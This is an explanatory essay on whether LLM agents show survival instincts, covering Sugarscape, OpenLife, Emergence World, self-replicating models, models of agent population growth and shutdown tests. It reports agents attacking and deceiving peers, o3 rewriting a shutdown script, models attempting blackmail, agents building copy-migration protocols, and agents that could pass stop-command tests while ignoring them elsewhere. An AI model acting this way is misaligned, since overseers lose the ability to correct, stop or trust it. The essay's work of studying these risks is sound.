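Sugarscape is a simulation from 1996 in which simple agents roam a grid and compete for food. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a version in which language models make the agents' decisions.

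The grid has 30 × 30 cells. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move, 1 to stay put, and 150 to reproduce, and gains 50 when it steps on a food cell. It can also send messages, give energy to a neighbour, or attack a neighbour, which kills the neighbour and takes its energy. The prompt lists these rules and sets no goal, but it includes a warning that an agent without energy will "die".

When food was plentiful, agents running GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to, and their numbers grew exponentially. But reproduction was on their list of available actions, so an agent choosing at random would sometimes have reproduced too.

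The harsher test put two agents next to each other with 20 units each and no food anywhere. In a separate experiment, the researchers told an agent to collect treasure in the north within 20 steps. Some agents had a safe route, while others had to cross poison and were warned that stepping on it would soon kill them.

| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared energy | Followed the task, safe route | Followed the task, poison |
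|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 33% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 83% |

(The sharing column is for the ordinary prompt.)

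Masumori and Ikegami don't give the number of trials, but it seems to be six per condition. Every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, and the averages and spreads they report for sharing also fit six trials. The figures for single models are therefore rough.

Five of the eight models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami write that larger models are more aggressive, but neither GPT-4.1 nor Claude Sonnet 4 attacked, and both are stronger than the small models in the same table. An agent also gained very little by killing the other, because with no food on the grid, the 20 extra units would last at most 20 more steps.

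The treasure results look stronger when the models are pooled. If each model had six trials per condition, agents followed the instruction in 45 of 48 trials with a safe route and 31 of 48 with poison, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some agents put survival before the task.

An agent that turned back may instead have treated the task as impossible, since a dead agent can't collect treasure. The three models that always went ahead got about 7 rows north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe route, which suggests that the poison usually killed them on the way. A cleaner test would let the agent finish the task before it died.

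### What the Sugarscape controls rule out

Most of the models could follow the instruction when the route was safe, so confusion about the task doesn't explain why they stopped at the poison. The researchers also replaced "attack and kill" in the prompt with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" and report similar behaviour, so the attacks don't depend on the word "kill".

For the game condition, Masumori and Ikegami added one sentence to the prompt: "You are a player in a simulation game." GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. The researchers suggest that the original attacks may have come from a genuine survival instinct, since they became rarer once the model was only playing. But the result fits at least as well with the objection that the model acts out whatever scene the prompt describes, because such a model would also behave differently when the scene becomes a game. With six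 trials per condition, a difference of this size would also come up by chance about 8% of the time.

A stronger control would keep the rules and change the vocabulary, so that agents collect "points" instead of energy and "leave the grid" instead of dying. Without this control, researchers can't tell whether the agents are responding to the rules or to words that people associate with survival.

Masumori and Ikegami think the behaviour comes from human writing, which they say is full of reasoning about survival that models absorb. If so, the training text may well have supplied the attacks, and they are emergent only in the weak sense that no score rewarded them.

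### Agents that rewrite their own files

The Sugarscape agents could not alter their own set-up. *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) was designed partly to let agents do so. It gave six agents online accounts, a budget and files describing themselves, and followed them on the open internet for about twelve weeks. The agents ran on four different language models.

The language model behind each OpenLife agent keeps no memory between sessions. At the start of each session, it reads files written in earlier sessions that describe the agent's identity and how it should act, and it can rewrite them. The agent is therefore embedded in a fairly literal sense, although it can't change the model's weights. Every call to the model costs money, and the researchers count running out of money as death.

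The first agent originally woke every five minutes. Dozens of times a night it spent a few cents and went back to sleep, which used up most of its daily budget. After the researchers lengthened the interval, the agent named itself sami and rewrote its self-description around a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

Each session soon ends and only the files persist, so an agent that tried to preserve itself would have to preserve its files. The agents took steps toward this. They set up a system for vouching for one another's identity, and a protocol that lets an encrypted copy of an agent move to another machine once the others agree that its host has died.

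The experiment began with a balance of $600, and no agent earned enough to keep running before the money ran out. From 9 May, the researchers paid a basic income of $15 a day. In mid-June, one agent, sami, sold a book of its essays for $5. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running.

The objection about prompts is especially serious for OpenLife, which is built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. OpenClaw's default prompt instructs agents not to pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April, the researchers deleted that clause and told the agents they were artificial life living in the real world. The number of messages the agents sent on their own initiative then rose steeply.

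No comparison group kept the old prompt, and the researchers changed other parts of the system during the run. The agents could also find out about the project online. Masumori and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate emergent behavior from the effects of the new description. They saw no agent try to escape containment or seize resources, but people monitored the agents throughout and could stop any of them.

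### Ten agents in a town

The start-up Emergence AI made survival an explicit goal for its agents. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents, that ran for 15 days. The towns had the same rules, roles and starting resources, and differed only in the language models behind the agents.

An agent's energy falls constantly. Recharging costs credits, and each agent starts with three. It can earn more by presenting its achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant, or it can ask for credits or steal them. The prompt warns "YOU WILL DIE" if energy reaches zero, and lists "to live" first among the ultimate goals. Punching, theft and arson are possible, but the agents' instructions label them crimes.

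| Model in the town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Confirmed false pleas of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Rose throughout | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | Rose quickly, then levelled off | 7 |

The town of Grok agents died out within four days, according to Fortune (2026). The agents running GPT-5-mini committed almost no crimes and cast no votes. Gizmodo reports that all ten of these agents died within a week because they did not take the actions they needed to survive.

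Warning agents about death in the prompt is not enough to make them survive. All fifty agents received the same warning and goal, but some models did nothing useful with them. The GPT-5-mini agents may not have been trying to survive, or they may just have been bad at operating in a world with more than 120 tools.

One agent in the Grok town wrote in messages that its energy was at 0% and that it was dying, and asked for a credit. It had about 15 credits at the time but never used them to recharge. This looks more like talk about survival than an effective attempt to survive.

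A false plea of poverty was a message in which an agent claimed to have no credits when the town's records showed that it had some. The Claude town had the most of these, although it had no crimes. The totals are of messages rather than separate schemes, so one claim sent to five neighbours counts five times.

The neighbours mattered too, as they did for evolved Core War programs. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and 0.4% in the mixed town. A Claude agent called Kade broke no rules in 1,826 actions among other Claude agents. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent burned down Kade's home twice, and Kade then threatened that agent once and stole from it twice.

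Akkil and colleagues report one representative run per town. They say repeated runs had the same general outcome, but they make no statistical claims. They used cheaper models instead of each company's best. Some assigned roles invited conflict. One agent's description, for example, included the instruction "Take what you can". Every town had the death warning and the goal of living, so the experiment compares models but can't isolate the effect of the prompt.

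### Changing only the goal

A smaller experiment, *The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026), tested one part of the prompt separately. It kept the survival rules fixed and varied what it asked the agents to maximize. The agents ran on five small models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Each setting had five runs of up to 30 rounds.

Thinking uses up an agent's energy in this world. If a model has S billion parameters and generates T tokens (short pieces of text), it pays

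cost = 0.015 × T × √S

A 4-billion-parameter model uses 30 units of energy per thousand tokens, and a 9-billion-parameter model uses 45. Agents earn between 200 and 800 units for a correct answer to an exam question, and share the reward if several of them solve it. An agent with no energy stops, but starts again if another agent donates some.

Every prompt presented staying active as the agent's primary motivation. The researchers then asked each agent to maximize either its own energy or the total energy of all the agents, depending on the version of the prompt.

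With the selfish goal, no agent in the main experiment donated, and the three smallest models stayed active in every round of every run. With the shared goal, the model Gemma 4 E4B spent 29% of its turns donating, and it ran out of energy in two of the five runs. Almost all donations went to the two largest models, which used the most energy and repeatedly ran out of it.

When the researchers made tokens cost the same for every model, no agent ran out and none donated, even with the shared goal. So the donations mainly served to restart agents that had stopped.

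In Avida, self-sacrifice spread over about 2,000 generations because it helped relatives. Here, changing the goal in the prompt was enough, without relatives or selection. This supports the objection, because it suggests that how hard these agents try to survive depends heavily on what they are asked to do. It falls short of a willingness to die, though, since a donor that stopped could start again.

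Hansen and colleagues also let agents sabotage a job for 10 units, so that nobody could earn anything from it. Agents did this only four times across all the runs, and in every case the model was Qwen3-8B with the selfish goal. Sabotage took a whole turn, so an agent that chose it could not use that turn to earn energy.

### Models that train their offspring

The Sugarscape agents could reproduce, but the experimenters' software created the offspring, which ran on the same language model as their parents. Hintze (2026) asked in *Self-Replicating Language Models* whether a language model could itself reproduce and pass on variation, rather than mutate other programs as one did in Digital Red Queen.

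The simplest way for a model to reproduce is to copy the file that contains its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Other researchers have tested whether AI agents have the skills to do this. But exact copies do not vary, so natural selection cannot act on them. Hintze therefore had each model produce instructions for training its offspring.

1. A controlled environment, which Hintze calls the box, prompts the model with the phrase "Let there be life!"
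2. The model writes out a string of text, its genome.
3. The box runs the genome as a program. The program builds a new model and trains it on the genome until the new model can reproduce the text from memory.
4. The box gives the new model the same prompt, and the cycle repeats.

A mutation occurs when a model makes a mistake in writing out its genome. Hintze started with a genome of 1,791 bytes and followed it for three generations, sampling 20 offspring genomes in each. The number of exact copies was 14 in the first generation, 15 in the second and 14 in the third. None of the other offspring genomes produced a working model, because almost any change to ordinary code breaks it. Ray had expected this of real machine languages.

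Hintze then added comments, which are lines the computer copies but doesn't run. In one offspring, the word "ever" in a comment became "evs." All 20 of its offspring inherited the error, and so did all 20 offspring of one of those.

To test selection, Hintze started a population of 100 models with a genome that produced exact copies only about 5.5% of the time. Each model had the same computing budget B. It spent C on its own training and R on each offspring, so the number of offspring was

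(B − C) / R, rounded down

With B = 40, C = 15.6 and R = 1, the ancestor had 24 offspring. After 16 generations, models made exact copies of themselves 92% of the time. Two mutations account for most of the improvement. Each accidentally disabled two settings, and together they made the model slightly larger and raised its learning rate.

In an earlier run, Hintze chose parents only by how few resources their training used. A mutant that barely trained filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. Its offspring could not replicate, and the population died out in the next generation.

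### What the lineages kept

Hintze also followed single lineages to see which parts of a genome last. One carried 100 facts, such as the capital of France, and at first the models could answer questions about all of them. Selection acted only on copying, and after 300 steps, 26 of the facts had mutated and the model answered 84 questions correctly. Another lineage carried a table for controlling a simple simulated agent. Selection acted on this table, which became perfect in 107 steps.

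In another experiment, models passed on their weights directly, and the program that copied the weights also mutated them. Hintze ran 100 populations at each of four mutation rates. Many lost the ability to replicate, and the rest improved only a little. In 12 populations at the highest rate, models evolved to write a # in the line of code that caused mutations. This turned the rest of the line into a comment, so the weights no longer changed. The Avida populations that switched off their own mutation had done much the same thing.

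The objection about human writing hardly applies to these small models, because they had no general training in human text and most learned only their own genomes. Their lineages persisted because some genomes produced more working copies than others. But replication did not emerge on its own, because the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the ancestral genomes at Hintze's request. When Hintze asked nine leading models to write a genome, five could also produce one that worked for at least two generations.

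Larger models are much harder to reproduce this way. Hintze trained a new model on text generated by Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters. After two days of training on a specialized processor, using about two billion tokens, the offspring copied the genome almost perfectly, but on standard benchmarks it had only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing. Hintze estimates that producing a population of 100 better copies would take about four and a half years on one high-end consumer graphics card.

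### How many agents it takes to grow

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models a population of AI agents that acquire computing resources without permission and use them to run more agents. The model applies to exact copies as well as to other agents that join, so the population can grow without evolving. The model does not include an aim of survival.

If each agent works alone, the population grows only if a single agent's chance of success is high enough. The number of agents makes no difference, because additions and losses both rise in proportion to it. Crawley and Tanaka then suppose that all N agents cooperate on one attempt per time interval. The average change over an interval is

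change in N = N × (κ × p(N) − μ)

Here p(N) is the chance that the attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents a success adds per existing agent, and μ is the share of agents lost in each interval, for instance because someone detects and shuts them down. The population grows if p(N) is greater than μ/κ.

Larger groups can search more possibilities, so the model assumes that the chance of failure falls slowly as the group grows:

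p(N) = 1 − (1 − p<sub>ref</sub>) × (N / N<sub>ref</sub>)<sup>−β</sup>

A test with N<sub>ref</sub> agents gives the success rate p<sub>ref</sub>, and β measures how much cooperation helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the population size at which growth begins:

N<sub>crit</sub> = N<sub>ref</sub> × ((1 − p<sub>ref</sub>) / (1 − μ/κ))<sup>1/β</sup>

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, growth requires 20%, and β is 0.035. The threshold is then

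16 × (0.9 / 0.8)<sup>1/0.035</sup> ≈ 463

For the table below, κ is 0.5 and μ is 0.1, which gives the required 20%.

| Agents | Chance of success | Average change per interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | −5.0% |
| 100 | 15.6% | −2.2% |
| 463 | 20.0% | 0 |
| 1,000 | 22.1% | +1.1% |
| 10,000 | 28.2% | +4.1% |

In a safety test with 16 agents, the population would shrink, even though a population of 1,000 of the same agents would grow on average. Ecologists call this kind of threshold in population size a strong Allee effect. It occurs in species whose members depend on one another to survive.

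The threshold is very sensitive to β. Crawley and Tanaka estimated β from published results on a software security benchmark and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With everything else unchanged, these values give thresholds from about 1,780 agents down to 88. Each estimate rests on only three group sizes, and the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can add to their own numbers.

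Cooperation may also stop helping beyond some group size. If extra agents eventually add nothing, the population may not grow at any size. If they get in one another's way, it may grow only within a range of sizes, such as about 760 to 2,610 agents in one of Crawley and Tanaka's examples. The model also assumes a constant rate of loss, but larger groups might be easier to detect.

Averages can also mislead, because all the agents depend on the same attempt. With the values in the table, a success multiplies the population by 1.4 and a failure by 0.9. A group of 1,000 grows slightly on average, but 22 successes and 78 failures in 100 attempts would shrink it by more than half (1.4<sup>22</sup> × 0.9<sup>78</sup> ≈ 0.44). Average growth is positive only because a few lucky populations grow a great deal. A typical population would need about 1,900 agents to grow.

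Crawley and Tanaka recommend that developers increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how success changes with group size. They don't claim that any existing population is near a threshold. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but it has published results on security tasks only for groups of up to 16.

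## Do the findings carry over to AI agents?

People who expect self-preserving behaviour from AI mostly argue that it will come from selection, from goals or from imitation. Digital evolution bears directly only on the argument from selection, and evidence for one source is not automatically evidence for another. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, for example, a population of AI agents can grow even though no member aims to survive. A single agent could also aim to survive without ever copying itself.

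### The argument from selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, gives the best-known version. In outline:

1. AI systems differ from one another, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread more than others.
2. Under these conditions, variants that are better at persisting and spreading become common, even if nobody wants them to.
3. An AI will often persist and spread better if it deceives people, gathers power or resists shutdown.
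4. Unless people prevent it, AI systems with these traits will therefore become common.

The first step is a claim about AI, so it needs evidence from AI systems. Digital evolution strongly supports the second step. Replicators took over about 40% of the runs in the BFF soup even though no score rewarded copying, and parasites spread in Tierra even though Ray had not written any.

The evidence for the third step is mixed. Tierra's hyper-parasites took over other programs' processors. But many of Andersen's Core War populations settled into harmless loops, and some Avida programs evolved to kill themselves because their deaths helped relatives.

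Hendrycks would probably call those Avida programs selfish, because he uses the word for any behaviour that spreads an organism's own information, including favouritism towards relatives, whether or not it is intended. Selfishness in this sense doesn't imply self-preservation. Suppose customers replace their AI assistant every year and prefer brands whose old version hands over smoothly to the new one. Assistants that make way for their successors would spread, even though each copy would stop running sooner than one that resisted replacement.

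### The argument from goals

Chin (2026), in *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, traces the second argument to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro argued that almost any efficient goal-directed system will try to improve itself, protect its goal from change, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. For shutdown, the reasoning is:

1. An agent has a goal that its actions can advance.
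2. It can foresee that it will make no more progress once someone switches it off.
3. It can do something to prevent this, and nothing else it cares about, such as obedience, matters more.
4. It therefore has a reason to prevent the shutdown, even if it places no value on survival.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later called this kind of reasoning instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would converge on the same means.

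Digital evolution provides no evidence for this argument, since the programs in a soup can't foresee anything. They show that persistence can evolve without foresight, but not what an agent with foresight would do.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry considers the argument weak. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that engineers have made chess computers stronger for decades without making them harder to control. Chess computers are a poor test, though, because they don't meet the second condition. A chess program searches only through moves on a board, so it never considers actions that would affect its off switch.

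A better objection is that present AI systems may not have the right kind of goals. Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* contrasts evolved animals, which have lasting drives, with programmed systems, whose narrow targets end with the task. This difference weakens the argument as applied to a chatbot that answers one question and stops. It matters less for an agent with a long task, because the argument requires only that the goal last until someone tries to switch the agent off.

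### The argument from imitation

The third argument applies specifically to language models.

1. A language model learns to continue text that people have written.
2. In that text, people and fictional machines usually resist when something threatens to destroy them.
3. A prompt can put a model in a similar situation, and if the model controls tools, what it writes has real effects.
4. The model may therefore resist shutdown because resistance is what usually comes next.

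Boudry uses this argument to reassure readers. On this view, a model that blackmails someone in a story about a rogue AI is not being deceitful, just as a model that declares its love in a romance is not in love. But Boudry accepts that a good imitation of a deceptive person can be worrying enough. If an agent disables its off switch because characters in novels do so, people can no longer use the switch to stop it.

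Soup programs aren't trained on any text, so they can't support this argument either. But they are useful for comparison, because imitation can't explain anything they do.

The three arguments lead to different predictions. Behaviour produced by selection should help copies spread. Behaviour that serves a goal should help with the task and disappear when the task no longer requires it. Imitated behaviour should follow the story it imitates, even where it achieves nothing, as when the Grok agent in Emergence World pleaded for a credit while it had about 15 unspent.

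### What varies, what is inherited and who copies

The conditions in the first step of the selection argument come from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Whether deployed AI meets them depends on what one counts as the evolving thing.

| What evolves | What varies | What the next version inherits | Who makes the copies | What decides which versions spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs in Tierra | Instructions | The parent's instructions, with errors | The programs | The platform's rules and the other programs |
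| Commercial AI models | Design, training data and weights | Methods, data and sometimes weights | Developers | Developers' tests and customers' choices |
| Instructions to an AI agent | Wording | An edited version of earlier wording | Users or their software | Which agents seem to work well |
| AI agents copying themselves without supervision | Whatever changes between copies | Whatever the agent copies | The agents | Available computers and people's efforts to delete the agents |

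Commercial models meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Hendrycks notes that models inherit some traits even when developers train them from scratch, because developers reuse designs and data that worked before. The case in the third row of the table is easier to study, and a recent experiment shows that selection can act on it quickly.

In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) ran populations of 20 agents. The agents all used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer, right or wrong.

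Agents lost 500 units for a wrong answer in one market and one unit for each token they wrote in another. When an agent went bankrupt, the software replaced it with a new one. Claude wrote the new agent's prompt by rewriting the prompt of one of the five most profitable survivors, with instructions only to vary the text. In a neutral version, the software replaced two random agents each round.

| Version | Correct answers, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
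|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| Neutral | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

In the second market, an agent that wrote 309 tokens per answer lost 209 units a round and was bankrupt after five rounds. Agents that wrote less lasted longer, and by the end their prompts contained lines such as "You are a silent calculator". The market did not penalize correct answers, but selection for short answers made accuracy collapse because the model needs to write out its working to get these problems right.

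Rewriting could have changed the prompts even without selection, and the neutral version tests for this. Its answers tended to become longer and better, though the changes were not statistically significant, so the collapse happened despite any such tendency. The rise in tokens in the first market was not significantly larger than in the neutral version, so it could be due to the rewriting.

No agent knew about the market, received feedback or remembered earlier rounds, so none could have planned its survival. The experiment therefore supports the second step of the selection argument for language-model agents, including the claim about traits that nobody wants. It provides little evidence about resistance to shutdown, because the agents could only give answers. Pilgrim and colleagues also acknowledge that their set-up resembles an ordinary evolutionary algorithm with money as the score.

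Resistance to correction could arise as a by-product in the same way. Chin observes that developers want agents that keep working despite setbacks, and that an agent that treats every interruption as a setback will resist correction. If persistence and resistance go together in language models as brevity and inaccuracy do, selecting for persistence would also produce resistance. The arithmetic experiment shows how this could happen but gives no reason to think that these two traits are linked.

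### Breeders and wild populations

Boudry and Friederich argue in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI development is more like animal breeding, which usually makes animals tamer, than like natural selection. People control which dogs breed, so aggressive dogs tend to leave fewer puppies. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild, and developers can likewise discard models that deceive or disobey.

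They accept that breeding technically meets Lewontin's conditions. But they object that Hendrycks uses these conditions to show that AI undergoes natural selection, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, where no breeder chooses. They also stress that a domesticated AI isn't necessarily safe, since an army could breed an AI to kill, as people have bred dogs to fight.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry draw a similar distinction in *Evolvable AI*. In "breeder" scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in "ecosystem" scenarios, selection arises in an open environment. They give Tierra as one example of an ecosystem scenario, and Boudry agrees, so the dispute is more about which kind of scenario AI is in than about digital evolution.

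Müller and colleagues doubt that breeding AI is safe even while people control it, because selecting AI for intelligence might help it escape, unlike selecting cows for milk. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, add that people can judge complex AI systems only by their outward behaviour, so tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Boudry replies that dog breeders also knew nothing about genes. But an AI model can sometimes tell when it is being tested, whereas a dog usually can't tell when a breeder is inspecting it.

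Boudry and Friederich argue that an AI would need to be selfish already to want to hide its selfishness from breeders, so hiding can't explain how selfishness evolves. Ofria's Avida experiment undermines part of this argument, because his programs evolved to hide their copying speed from a test without wanting anything.

Boudry and Friederich also argue that developers would notice and respond before such a trait could build up over many generations. Ofria did notice and eventually solved the problem, so a breeder can fail at first and still succeed, provided the trait shows up somewhere outside the test.

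The comparison works only if something rewards the trait that the test penalizes. In Avida, faster programs automatically left more descendants. For an AI agent, the reward would have to come from training or customers. Suppose developers keep the agents that finish the most tasks, but reject any that ignore a stop command in a test. An agent that ignores stop commands only outside the test could finish the most tasks and still pass. Boudry replies that AI companies retrain models that misbehave, and cites rising scores on alignment tests as a sign that domestication works. Rising scores are good news if the tests are sound, but Ofria's programs also passed their test while behaving differently outside it.

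All these authors agree that unsupervised replication would be dangerous. Boudry and Friederich call AI systems that replicate this way "feral". *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* objects that computers can't evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate entirely without human help. Müller and colleagues think AI is getting close to doing so, and cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves to other machines.

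If AI agents did replicate in the wild, efforts to remove them could select for agents that are harder to remove, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* describes this as a general risk of imperfect control. Suppose each agent makes 20 copies before it stops, and defenders delete 96% of them before they can replicate. An average of 0.8 copies per agent remain, so the population shrinks. If defenders delete only 90% of one variant's copies, two per agent remain, and that variant doubles every generation. Boudry expects an arms race like the one against computer viruses, which has lasted decades without a catastrophe, but still supports banning the release of self-replicating agents.

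Breeding and wild evolution can also be hard to tell apart. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy and modify the model. Müller and colleagues regard this as closer to ecology than to farming, while Boudry compares it to the many independent farmers who bred medieval crops. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes that regulators assess whether a whole deployed agent system can evolve, in addition to testing what its model can do.

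### An agent that could rewrite itself but won't

Researchers can use mathematical models of ideal agents to examine the argument from goals without relying on any particular AI system. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2015) summarizes several of these models, including Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring's work from 2011 and 2012 on agents whose code or memory can change.

In the first model, the agent is separate from its environment but can rewrite its own program. A history h is the list of the agent's actions and observations so far, ha is that history followed by an action a, and hao is ha followed by an observation o. The utility u(h) measures how good a history is according to the agent's goal. The agent assigns probability ρ(o | ha) to observing o after ha, and the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later results count for less.

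A self-modifying agent π takes a history and returns a pair ⟨a, π′⟩. It performs action a, and the program π′ makes the next decision. If π′ is the same as π, the agent has left itself unchanged. The value of running program π is

v(π, h) = u(h) + γ × v(π′, ha), where ⟨a, π′⟩ = π(h)

v(π, ha) = Σ<sub>o</sub> ρ(o | ha) × v(π, hao)

The first line adds the current utility to the discounted value of what follows. The second line averages over the possible observations. The optimal agent, π\*, always picks the action and program with the highest value, and keeps its current program unless another is strictly better.

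Hibbard proves that π\* never modifies itself. The proof assumes the opposite and derives a contradiction.

1. Suppose that after some history h, π\* does switch to another program. Then there is an action a and a program π′ with v(π′, ha) > v(π\*, ha).
2. Both values are averages over the same observations with the same probabilities. For at least one observation o, therefore, v(π′, hao) > v(π\*, hao). Call this longer history h′.
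3. The utility u(h′) is the same for both programs, so the difference must come from what they choose next. If π′ chooses ⟨b, σ⟩ and π\* chooses ⟨c, τ⟩, then v(σ, h′b) > v(τ, h′c).
4. But π\* always chooses the pair with the highest value, so no other pair can be better. This contradicts step 3.

The agent uses its current goal to judge every possible replacement. If it values stamps, it can foresee that it would collect fewer of them if it valued coins instead, so it doesn't make that change.

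This result supports Omohundro's claim that agents will protect their goals, but only for an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It does not show that the agent will protect its hardware, because the proof assumes that the environment can affect the agent only through observations. Under that assumption, nothing can damage the agent or switch it off.

### When the environment can write to the agent

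Orseau and Ring also studied agents that store their memory in the environment, where other things can change it. Such an agent can look for inconsistencies, such as an action in its record that its program would never have chosen, but Orseau and Ring concluded that it can't always be certain whether something has altered its memory.

They constructed an environment of this kind in which every deterministic agent, meaning one that always makes the same choice in the same state, receives no reward. An agent that picks randomly among |A| actions receives an average reward of 1/|A|, or a quarter if there are four actions. Hibbard compares this to matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. A predictable player can lose every time but would win half the time by choosing at random.

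Hibbard suggests that an agent could partly defend itself by keeping a secret key in a small memory that nothing else can read or change, and using the key to compute a check code for the rest of its memory. If something without the key altered the rest of the memory, the code would almost certainly no longer match. Protecting the key becomes useful for nearly any goal, so the agent has a new reason to defend part of itself.

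The Tierra parasite whose registers a hyper-parasite overwrites is in a similar position, except that it can't check anything.

In a further model, Orseau and Ring removed the boundary altogether. The environment runs the agent's program π<sub>1</sub>, and the result is another program, π<sub>2</sub>, then π<sub>3</sub>, and so on. There are no separate actions or observations. The value of a sequence of programs up to time t is

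v(π<sub>1:t</sub>) = Σ ρ(π<sub>t+1</sub> | π<sub>1:t</sub>) × [γ<sub>t+1</sub> × u(π<sub>1:t+1</sub>) + v(π<sub>1:t+1</sub>)]

The sum covers every program that could come next, and ρ is now the probability that the environment produces that program. The best agent is the highest-value starting program among those short enough to fit the available hardware.

A BFF program fits this description quite well, but it has no utility function, so no sequence is better or worse for it.

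In this model, persistence has value to an agent only if it raises utility. The best starting program might preserve itself or arrange for a more capable program with the same goal to replace it. Such an agent would protect its goal more reliably than its running program. Whether it preserves itself or arranges a replacement depends on ρ, and Hibbard points out that the model provides no way to calculate ρ for the real world.

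Hibbard himself proposes an agent that learns the value of different actions from its record. If its results improved after past increases in computing power, it will predict that further increases will help and try to obtain them. It can also learn that damage to itself leads to worse results, something the agent in the proof cannot represent.

### Shutdown tests

Several organizations have tested whether real models resist shutdown. In a 2025 experiment that Chin describes, Palisade Research gave models a series of mathematics problems and warned them that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 disabled or rewrote the script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when Palisade told it to allow the shutdown.

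In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave 16 models from several companies control of email in a fictional firm. Some learned that an executive planned to shut them down and was having an affair, and several tried blackmail. Anthropic had deliberately removed less harmful ways for the models to achieve their goals.

Chin attributes these results to goals. The model had a task, shutdown would have kept it from doing the task, and it had the tools to prevent the shutdown. Chin rejects the idea that the models have an animal-like survival instinct, and adds that the tests were artificial and that Anthropic had not seen such blackmail in real use.

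Boudry attributes this kind of behaviour to imitation, and Anthropic's later work gives this reading some support. When the company trained Claude on examples of good principles and stories about well-behaved AI, the blackmail rate in its test fell from 65% to 19%. Newer models rarely or never blackmail in the original test. These results suggest that stories can influence this behaviour, so they may have helped to produce it. But the training could also have changed the model's goals.

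Another result fits imitation better than a goal of finishing the problems. Palisade found that models resisted shutdown more when told they would never run again. That warning should make little difference to a model that cares only about the current problems, because shutdown interrupts them either way. But it does make shutdown sound more like death. A goal could still explain the result if models that weren't given the warning expected to finish the problems later.

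Other findings are harder to explain with a simple version of the imitation argument. In Anthropic's test, Claude attempted blackmail much more often when its reasoning treated the situation as real. If Claude were only playing a part, one might expect it to attempt blackmail at least as often when it thought the situation was fictional.

Palisade also suggested that the behaviour may come from training on mathematics and coding, which rewards models for reaching the right answer. A model that gets round obstacles earns more reward, and a shutdown script is an obstacle. On this view, the behaviour is a learned habit and does not require a plan to survive or a story about survival.

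An experiment could separate these explanations by making shutdown help the task. For instance, the final answer could count only after the model has stopped. A model that pursues the task would then shut down, while a model that imitates characters who fear death might still resist.

### How AI agents differ from programs in a soup

Soup programs are tiny and have no foresight, but the argument from selection doesn't require foresight, and Pilgrim's agents adapted without using it. Foresight could still change how selection works. Boudry and Friederich suggest that intelligent AI systems might plan their own successors, and then their evolution would no longer be blind.

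Experimenters also invented the rules of each soup. Parasites could evolve under Tierra's rules, for example, but not under Avida's default rules. The findings are therefore that a behaviour is likely to spread if the rules allow it, mutation can produce it and it leads to more copies. Whether this applies to a particular AI agent depends on what the agent can read, change and copy. Even a very capable agent is outside the conditions in which soup programs evolved if it can't start a new copy of itself.

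The difference in training goes deeper. Developers mostly train neural networks by gradient descent, which changes each weight w a little in whichever direction reduces a measured error L:

new w = w − η × ∂L/∂w

The fraction ∂L/∂w is how fast the error rises as the weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. Natural selection instead changes the share of each type in a population:

new share = old share × fitness / average fitness

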